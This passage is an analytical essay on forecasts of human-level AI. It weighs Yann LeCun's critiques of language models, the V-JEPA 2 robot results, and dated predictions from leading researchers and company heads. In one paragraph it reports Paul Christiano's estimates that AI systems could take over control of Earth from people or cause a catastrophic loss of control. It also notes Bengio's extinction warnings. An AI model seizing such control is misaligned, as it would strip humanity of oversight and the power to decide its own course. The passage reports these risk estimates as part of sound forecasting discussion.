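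LeCun rules out the next few years more firmly than other researchers do. In 2023, he said human-level AI would "clearly not" arrive within five years, while ESPAI's respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. Most of them would probably still have agreed that it was unlikely by the end of 2028.

LeCun is known as a skeptic largely because he is compared with people who expect faster progress. In January 2026, Amodei told an audience at Davos that AI would reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two years, according to Fortune (2026). An estimate of ten years sounds skeptical by comparison, even though it is earlier than the date from ESPAI's latest round.

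## Why LeCun thinks language models will not get there

LeCun argues that text holds too little information about the world for a machine to learn from it alone, that an LLM's small mistakes add up over a long answer, and that LLMs can't predict the effects of their actions. His arguments about text and mistakes look weaker in late 2026 than when he first made them, but his doubts about LLMs' ability to deal with the physical world have held up better.

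### How much a child sees

In his February 2026 keynote in India, LeCun said that the public text on the internet totals about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) bytes. According to Hindustan Times, he said this was roughly the amount of visual information a child receives in the first four years of life. He concluded that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun's total follows if the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, or one byte per second for each of roughly 2 million nerve fibers:

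16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun's earlier version of this comparison favored the child far more. In March 2024, he estimated in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, ten times the later figure. He compared the resulting total for the child, about 10¹⁵ bytes, with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a blog post that repeats LeCun's calculation, puts the child's data at 50 times that of the biggest LLMs.

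By 2026 LeCun had cut his figure for vision to a tenth and raised his figure for text fivefold, so the child no longer had 50 times as much data as the model, but about the same amount. He drew the same conclusion from both versions, so his argument can't depend much on the exact ratio.

Raw bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. A child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing. A physics textbook page of a few thousand bytes may summarize decades of experiments. Much of what the eye sends is repetition, because neighboring fibers carry similar brightness signals and the view changes little from moment to moment.

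LeCun has a good answer to this, which Le reports: self-supervised learning needs repetition. In this kind of training, a system hides part of its data and learns to predict it from the rest. It can learn that a ball rolling behind a sofa will come out on the other side only because the earlier and later parts of the video are related. A system would learn nothing from random static, since no part of the static helps to predict any other. But static takes up as many bytes as a film of the ball, so this answer implies that counting bytes isn't enough.

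LeCun's own research suggests that the amount of video isn't the main obstacle either. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, describes a system trained on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the system still understands far less than a four-year-old does. The video was low-resolution and the system could only watch, whereas a child can push a cup off a table to see what happens.

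A better version of the argument is about how efficiently people learn. In the essay *AI Learning Efficiency*, a parent estimates that a child hears at most 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The LLM in Le's calculation reads about 7.5 trillion words, roughly 70,000 times as many. LeCun made the same point about driving in a 2024 lecture at Columbia University, where he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

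These comparisons show that people learn in some way that LLMs don't. Machines may not have to learn that way, because a company can train an LLM on trillions of words, far more than a child could ever hear. The efficiency gap matters most where data is scarce. There is no internet-sized record of what a surgeon's fingers feel, so a machine that needs 70,000 times as much experience as a trainee may never get enough.

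LeCun's conclusion is also about training "only on text," which no longer describes the leading models. They take in images too, and companies train them on the results of the models' own attempts at mathematics and programming, which don't come from the internet.

### Errors that add up

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In a 2023 post, LeCun called such models "exponentially diverging and doomed." If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the answer, then

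chance that all *n* steps are right = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being right. At 1,000 steps the chance is 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,000. Lower error rates help a great deal:

| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that steps fail independently at the same rate and that nothing later can repair a mistake. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute these assumptions. They cite research in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. Most of the others follow from grammar or from what the text has already established, so a model rarely gets them wrong in a way that matters. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore separate *k* key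 tokens from the rest:

chance of a correct answer ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_other)^(*n* − *k*)

If each of an answer's 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.004%, but it rises to 40% if only 90 key tokens can be wrong.

Most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer mistakes. A 1% error rate means ten mistakes on average over 1,000 tokens, but only about one over 90. If all ten mistakes fell on the 90 key tokens, each of those tokens would have an 11% error rate, and the chance of a correct answer would be below 0.003%, slightly worse than in LeCun's version. Uneven error rates alone therefore don't make long answers more likely to be correct. The chance improves because many errors are harmless, such as choosing a slightly worse synonym.

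Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, since even a book may depend on a limited number of decisions. If so, reliability would fall far more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. But they also treat the 9% share as roughly stable, which would mean that a text twice as long has about twice as many key tokens. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

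Self-correction is a stronger reply. A model that detects a wrong step can go back and fix it, and an outside checker can catch mistakes the model misses. If 1% of steps go wrong, but a checker catches 99% of those and makes the model try again, only about 0.01% of the accepted steps are wrong. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps then rises from 0.004% to about 90%. This takes only about ten extra attempts.

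In mathematics the checking can be almost perfect. A computer verifies every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so a bad step doesn't get through. Without such checks, an AI that made just one mistake per 100,000 lines would have only a 0.005% chance of writing a sound million-line proof. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent computer-checked results, on the Navier–Stokes equations and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Such proofs show that AI built around LLMs can complete extremely long chains of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems will inevitably go off course.

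LeCun could answer that the checker is essential and isn't part of the LLM. That may be true, but forecasts of human-level AI concern what machines can do, and companies can attach a checker to an LLM without waiting for a new kind of AI.

When there is no reliable way to check answers, a system can attempt a question several times and choose the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems without further training. This voting works when the attempts make different mistakes. If a model never learned a fact, every attempt may give the same wrong answer, and voting will select it.

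Errors can also depend on one another in a way that helps LeCun's case. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out a simple model in which earlier mistakes stay in the text and make later ones more likely:

chance of error at step *t* ≈ *q* × (1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1)

Here *q* is the error rate when everything so far is correct, and *c* is the influence of earlier mistakes. If both were 1%, the error rate at step 100 would be 2.7%. These values are invented for this example, and the paper gives no measured ones. Still, many people have seen a chatbot defend an early mistake for the rest of a conversation.

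LeCun's formula is therefore most useful as a warning about long tasks that nobody can check along the way. A programmer can find out within seconds whether a program passes its tests, but a manager may wait years to learn whether a strategy was wrong, and a surgeon can't undo a cut and try again.

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun's third objection concerns agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that almost none of them could predict the results of their actions, which he called "a very bad way to produce an action." Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world."

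Two months earlier he had gone further, saying that agentic systems "cannot exist" without the ability to predict consequences, and that LLMs lack it. Read literally, that is wrong, because agents built on LLMs already write most of Anthropic's code. They manage this partly by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. This works well for fixing programs because a failed attempt does little harm, but someone who learned surgery this way would injure patients.

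LLMs can also predict some physical consequences. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can imagine how a scene would change after a movement, for example which objects would then be closest together. On real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of the questions about relative position correctly, while people answered 87.2% correctly. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs have no idea what an action will do.

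Knowing where a cup will end up is still much easier than moving it there. LeCun often says that no robot can do what a cat can do. A cat can judge a jump onto a narrow shelf it has never seen before, adjust in midair and land without knocking over a vase. The gap is partly due to hardware, since engineers can't match a cat's muscles or sense of touch. But HLMI requires machines to do physical work, so hardware limits matter to the forecast as much as software limits do.

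Many roboticists would agree with LeCun about the current gap. AAAI (2025), a panel report on the future of the field, states that nobody can yet build a robot that performs at a human level across a broad range of tasks. But the panel saw no fundamental obstacle to building one, and thought researchers might already have some or most of the necessary parts.

### World models and JEPA

LeCun instead proposes giving machines a world model, so that they can predict the results of many possible actions before taking any of them.

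LeCun thinks that training a system to predict the next frame of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next word, is the wrong way to build a world model. He thinks this approach works for language because words are discrete, but fails for continuous, noisy data such as video. An LLM can give each token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a street scene, in which thousands of leaves might each move in countless ways.

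A simple system that has to predict one frame under such uncertainty tends to produce a blurry average. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the guess with the smallest average squared error for each pixel is a faint ball on both sides, which never happens. Modern video generators can avoid the blur by producing one sharp possibility at a time, but they still use much of their computation on details that don't matter for deciding what to do.

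LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), doesn't predict pixels at all. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, a video version of it, as follows:

1. They hide parts of a video.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers called a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these numbers to guess the representation of the hidden parts.
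4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder looks at the whole video and produces the representation that the predictor should have guessed.
5. The training process adjusts the encoder and predictor to make the difference between the guess and the target smaller.

The system never has to redraw the scene, so its representation can include the path of a moving car and leave out the position of every leaf. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

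If the encoder gave every video the same list of numbers, the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. The slowly changing copy helps prevent this because the training process can't directly adjust the targets to make them easier to predict.

V-JEPA 2 learns from video without information about actions, so it can't predict what an action will do. To turn it into a world model for a robot arm, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and a record of the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next representation from the current one and a proposed movement.

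To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a bowl. It then looks for the actions that minimize

distance = | predicted representation after the actions − representation of the goal |

The robot begins by considering hundreds of random movements. It predicts the result of each and keeps those that would bring it closest to the goal. It uses them to generate a better set and repeats the process. Then it makes the best movement it has found, takes a new picture and plans again.

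### What V-JEPA 2 can do

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. Each percentage below is an average over ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
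| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These results are impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar room but far below what a toddler can do with a cup. They are also imprecise, because with 20 trials, chance alone could move a result of 65% by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at only grasping one, even though placing it requires grasping it first. The two tests used different goal pictures, which may explain some of that difference.

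A second comparison tests LeCun's view of generative methods more directly. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a model that predicts the future by generating video, to plan movements for the same kind of arm. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities. In the one laboratory where they ran this comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC successfully placed a cup in 80% of trials and Cosmos in none. These results support the claim that planning takes less computation when a model predicts representations. But Assran and colleagues believe they were the first to use Cosmos to control a robot, so a team that specialized in it might have done better.

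Neither comparison included an LLM, so they don't show that an LLM couldn't control the arm. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM, and the combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. That was the best result at the time for a language model of its size. JEPA may become a useful part of LLM-based systems instead of replacing them.

The planning was also quite limited. In the comparison with Cosmos, the robot planned only one movement ahead, and each movement was limited to about 13 centimeters. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers had to supply pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

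Looking further ahead is hard partly because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. A robot choosing among 10 movements has 100 possible sequences of two movements and 10 billion sequences of ten. Its predictions also get worse the further ahead it looks, because each one builds on the last. Assran and colleagues call this "error accumulation," and LeCun considers the same problem fatal for LLMs. The robot limits these errors by looking at the real scene after every movement, much as a programming agent runs its code after every change.

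Since leaving Meta, LeCun has been developing the approach at AMI Labs. Observer's report on his June 2026 VivaTech appearance describes the company's plans for industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and health care, but gives no test results. The Meta experiments are still the clearest public evidence for his approach, and they are a long way from showing that it leads to human-level AI.

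At Brown, LeCun said that within five years, "at the very best," researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. This is firmer than his other 2026 statements about timing. It rules out human-level AI before about April 2031, so he disagrees with people who expect it in 2030.

### Good at proofs, worse at seeing

The long computer-checked proofs count heavily against LeCun's 2024 claim that LLMs can't reason in any reasonable sense. They are consistent with his February 2026 description of LLMs as strong in areas "where language supports reasoning," among which he named programming, mathematics and law. They provide little evidence about whether an LLM could find its way around a kitchen.

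The best recent evidence for LeCun's side comes from simple questions about pictures. Kelly and colleagues at Google released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, some in text and some with images. One image shows a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Another task is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

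The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of the same question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

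Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong at least once, and where a wrong answer would look absurd. The exam therefore can't show how often models fail at ordinary visual tasks, but it does show that their remaining mistakes on questions like these are mostly mistakes in seeing. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also finds consistent weaknesses in current models.

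Other results from the exam give LeCun less support. The five best models solved every group of related questions at least once in four tries, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but use them unreliably. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months. Companies may be able to fix an unreliable skill with more training, but a missing skill might require the new kind of AI that LeCun wants.

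Other tests suggest that the problem is more than carelessness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 mistakes by 24 models. It attributed 53% to misperceiving what was in the picture, 41% to misjudging things the picture only implied, such as what was behind an obstacle, and only 5% to faulty logic. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so taking a vote among several models would often produce the same mistake.

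*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles like the ones websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across the models tested, misreading the screen caused 57.1% of the failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. The models clicked and dragged accurately.

The most important finding for LeCun's case is that misperception still caused 85 of 129 failures on tasks where the models could see the results of their actions. Self-correction defeats the compounding-error argument only if the system can detect when something has gone wrong. When a proof fails, Lean identifies the exact line, but a model looking at a picture of a badly placed cup has to detect the mistake itself, and it may be using the same faulty perception that caused it.

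This fits LeCun's view that language is easy for machines compared with the physical world, but it doesn't show that his remedy is necessary. Misjudging depth in a still image could be a lasting limit of LLMs, or better visual training could fix it. GPT-6 Astra's strong results on FlowBench make a fix quite plausible. For now, the evidence gives more reason to expect a long wait for machines that can do every physical job than for machines that can do most work at a computer.

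### How many researchers share his doubt

LeCun often criticizes the AI industry for becoming "LLM-pilled," meaning too sure that larger language models will lead to human-like intelligence. Many academics share his doubt. In a survey for the AAAI panel's report, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* attributes this view to 76% of 475 researchers. Far fewer than 475 may have answered the question, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with bodies. People who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

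The sample also leaned toward universities. According to AAAI, 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students. Staff at companies that scale LLMs would probably have given different answers, though they also have more reason to believe in scaling.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the report's panel, gave Live Science a reason for doubt that differs from LeCun's. He said current systems rely on "large feedforward circuits," in which information passes through the network in one direction. Such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and they leave gaps. As an example, he said ordinary players can beat Go programs that are supposed to be superhuman.

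Recent models partly get around this limit by writing out their reasoning and reading it back, which lets them run the same circuit many times on one problem. Russell also said that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been incremental and expensive. That claim was easier to defend in early 2025, when Live Science reported that GPT-5 had still not appeared, than after the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

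Most respondents who shared LeCun's doubt probably didn't share his solution. AAAI asked how much symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic, would be needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most members thought neural networks alone wouldn't be enough. A JEPA, LeCun's design, is a neural network, so these respondents would presumably think it was missing something too.

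The survey's respondents were closer to LeCun on the importance of having a body. Among the 31% who answered those questions, three quarters agreed that it mattered for the future of AI research. But in its chapter on the subject, the panel warned that a machine can't learn how to act by passively watching video, and V-JEPA 2 gets nearly all its training that way.

People can doubt scaling without expecting AGI to arrive late, as the Cybernews poll showed. The majority who thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough was smaller in that poll than in the earlier AAAI survey, but the respondents and the question were different, so the gap doesn't show that confidence in scaling has grown.

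## What other leading researchers and company heads say

Well-known people in AI have given dates for human-level or superhuman AI ranging from 2027 to beyond 2050. Few give probabilities, and hardly any two are forecasting the same event. The table lists a dated statement from each of nine people, plus an earlier one where the comparison is useful.

| Person | When | Forecast | Earlier view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
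| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary is slightly more likely than not in 2027 | August 2026: even chance before 2029 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | Early superintelligence in "a couple of years" (about 2028) | Late 2025: AGI is poorly defined and more or less behind us |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years (2028 or 2029) | January 2026: 5 to 10 years (2031 to 2036) |
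| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2026 | AI able to do most or all jobs in "much less than 5 years" | January 2025: better than almost everyone at almost everything in two to three years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2026 | AI smarter than people in 3 to 10 years (2029 to 2036) | Might happen within 10 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | February 2026 | No date; a single "AGI moment" may never come | By May 2025: human-level AI in a few years or in decades |
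| Andrej Karpathy, Anthropic | October 2026 | No date; a few professionals see "the curve going vertical" | October 2025: AI agents "just don't work" |
| Gary Marcus | June 2026 | No AGI this decade | No earlier date to compare |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog in 2048 | No earlier date to compare |

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize in Physics. On November 11, 2026, he said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within 10 years, but that the safety researcher Paul Christiano was now talking about the next 18 months. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reproduces a social media post saying that Christiano had convinced Hinton, but Hinton's own words show only that the warning frightened him. A few days later, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that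 Hinton had given a range of 3 to 10 years on American television.

Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was also forecasting a different event, a takeover in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of people. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), he put the risk at roughly 50% if laboratories build as fast as they can. In September he had given a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. The later estimate assumes that nobody intervenes, so comparing the two doesn't show how far his opinion moved.

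Bengio's figure of five to ten years is also about danger. In May 2026, The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* described it as the time in which major risks could materialize. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) had reported a similar warning the previous October in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. On human-level AI itself, Bengio had told a Montreal conference that "it could be a few years, it could be decades," according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*.

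By February 2026, Yoshua Bengio thought the question had become "meaningless." Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio thinks AI may stay very good at some complex tasks and very bad at some simple ones, so it could be dangerous long before it matches people at everything. He was no less worried in November, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

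The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports the forecast Amodei made in January 2025, which points to 2027 or 2028. His phrase "much less than 5 years," from an essay that Mint quotes, could mean 2028 again or 2030. The two statements therefore don't show his date getting closer.

Altman's forecast is harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* quotes him as saying that by the end of 2028, more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centers than outside them. This forecast is about total capacity, so enough copies of a system that is good at office work could make it true even if people remained better at surgery.

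### AI that speeds up AI research

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to take over AI research first. Better AI would then build still better AI, speeding up progress even without more chips or people.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They expect the first, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. This AI would be good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that the second, a "top-expert-dominating" AI, arrives before 2028. It would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

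The biggest single reason for their new dates is METR's study of Anthropic, published in early November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple way to get nearly the same number is to treat speedups as multiplying together:

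speedup due to AI = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. They responded by estimating the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several new ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
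| Extending the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because the methods rely heavily on the same few months of progress, much of it at one company. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors.

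However, OpenAI's models showed only a slight increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones, which also reports that OpenAI released richer data than METR could. The difference between the two companies could be real, or the measure could be too noisy to show much over a few months.

The forecasters' past revisions are another reason for caution. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives Lifland's median date for top-expert-dominating AI as 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in both November 2025 and January 2026. New evidence then moved it sharply earlier. A forecast that sensitive to new evidence could move later again if the next study of a laboratory is disappointing.

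Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that even if METR is right, its study is evidence about automating AI research, which many people who predict later dates already expect. They doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. A program that trains small models can run thousands of experiments in a day, but an AI learning surgery or diplomacy needs data that it can't produce on its own computers. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove part of Anthropic's acceleration.

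Views within Anthropic range from confident to cautious. Jack Clark, a co-founder, wrote in May 2026 that AI research without any human involvement was at least 60% likely by the end of 2028, according to Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*. The following month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described AI that designs its own successor as "not inevitable." It also reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The company's progress may not have increased as much as its code output.

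### Learning on the job, reliability and physical skill

Hassabis has changed his forecast more than anyone else in the table except perhaps Kokotajlo. In December 2025 and January 2026 he said 5 to 10 years. By about the start of June he said 2030, give or take a year. In October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The middle of his range moved about five years closer in nine months.

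Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) partly attributes this to progress with AI agents. It also reports that Hassabis said in April that continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning were still missing. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, similarly said in May that AI couldn't yet learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026).

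Continual learning matters because most jobs go on longer than any single task. A new accountant who misreads a client's records on Monday should do better by Friday, and much better after a year. An AI model learns during training and doesn't automatically update its knowledge as it works. It can keep notes, but it may lose track of the important ones. An AI could therefore do better than the accountant on any given afternoon and still be the worse employee. The gap could close quickly if better notes are enough, but if models need a new way of learning, nobody knows how long that will take.

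Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, quickly changed his opinion of how reliable AI agents are. In October 2025 he dismissed them on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an episode titled "AGI is still a decade away." By December, agents were doing about 80% of his coding. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he still advised watching them "like a hawk," because they made the subtle mistakes of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev." Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that in October 2026 he said work that had taken highly experienced professionals years could now take weeks.

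Marcus and Brooks give the latest dates. Marcus, who has long criticized the idea that larger neural networks are enough to reach human-level intelligence, adopts the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos in January for expecting AGI to take longer. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Hassabis also said that AGI must have physical intelligence, and that robotics was "still way off" the abilities of athletes.

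Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, thinks most people underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that can function in the ordinary world. In the same 2018 list of predictions on his blog, he said that before 2050 no robot would understand people as a six-year-old does. The forecast predates ChatGPT by almost five years, so it is weak evidence of how he would judge today's models. But machines have made less progress at the physical skills he had in mind than at writing and mathematics.

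### Matching the definitions

Some of these disagreements are much smaller when people answer the same question. Kokotajlo talks about 2027, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, has a median of 2040 for full automation, so they seem to be 13 years apart. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both estimate the chance that a runaway improvement in AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is over 50% likely, and Erdil about 20%.

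Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree, but about probabilities. Erdil would not be astonished if Kokotajlo were right, and Kokotajlo's own numbers give Erdil a good chance of being right. Although Erdil works at a leading laboratory, his date of 2040 is also close to 2042, the year by which ESPAI's latest estimate gives a 50% chance of HLMI.

Marcus and Hassabis didn't disagree in January, when they used the same definition of AGI and Hassabis's range began in 2031. Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029, so they seem to disagree. However, the accounts of his October interview define AGI by the full range of human cognitive abilities and don't mention sport or robots. If he has dropped the requirement for physical skill, part of the five-year shift in his forecast comes from an easier target. If he hasn't, he now expects a machine with an athlete's control of its body within three years, which would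 be a much bolder forecast.

In another respect, Hassabis's AGI seems harder to reach than HLMI. He proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and checking whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Almost no human worker could pass this test. If a company had software in 2028 that did every office job, Hassabis could still consistently say that AGI had not arrived.

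Bengio declines to name a date, but his position is compatible with nearly everyone else's forecast because he questions whether human-level AI will arrive at a single moment. Altman, too, may differ from the others more in how he uses the term AGI than in what he expects to happen. The interviewer Alex Kantrowitz recalled Altman saying in late 2025 that he wished people could agree AGI had already gone by. Asked about this, Hassabis said that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term."

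The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that people's "timelines" may refer to the time until a system is created, until it first has large effects on the physical world, or until people can no longer change course. Those events could be years apart. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even and warns against expecting superintelligence that year.

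Some disagreement remains even when the definitions match. Amodei expects AI that could do most or all jobs well before 2031, while the researchers in ESPAI gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The cost condition in HLMI and the difference between "most" and "all" can explain some of that gap, but probably no more than a decade of it. The main remaining disagreement, which Tadepalli identifies, is about how quickly skill at AI research will turn into skill at everything else.

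### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with each of 25 researchers and gives their reasoning in more depth than a survey can. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

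Participants at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. But 15 participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell which were good. In 11 interviews, participants said limited computing power could slow progress.

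Several people named evidence that would change their minds. Some looked to AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that AI completes at a given success rate. They expected it to grow from one or two hours to 40 hours or more. Others wanted proof that AI could do original work, such as finding a new algorithm. AI has since produced original mathematics, so some of these people have probably revised their views.

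The sample makes it hard to generalize from the study to other researchers. The team invited 182 people, and about 14% agreed to take part. The team found ten participants through personal contacts or recommendations, and seven had written papers on related subjects, so the group had probably thought about self-improving AI far more than their colleagues had. The contrast between companies and universities is based on seven current laboratory researchers and nine academics. Five of the academics were PhD students, so seniority could explain part of the contrast.

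The analysis has weaknesses too. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude, made by one of the companies whose staff took part, sorted answers for the charts. In the summary, 17 people expected the best research systems to stay internal, but this count is doubtful because, according to the results section, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. The interviews ended a few months before coding agents improved enough to change Karpathy's mind.

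### What Anthropic's staff expect

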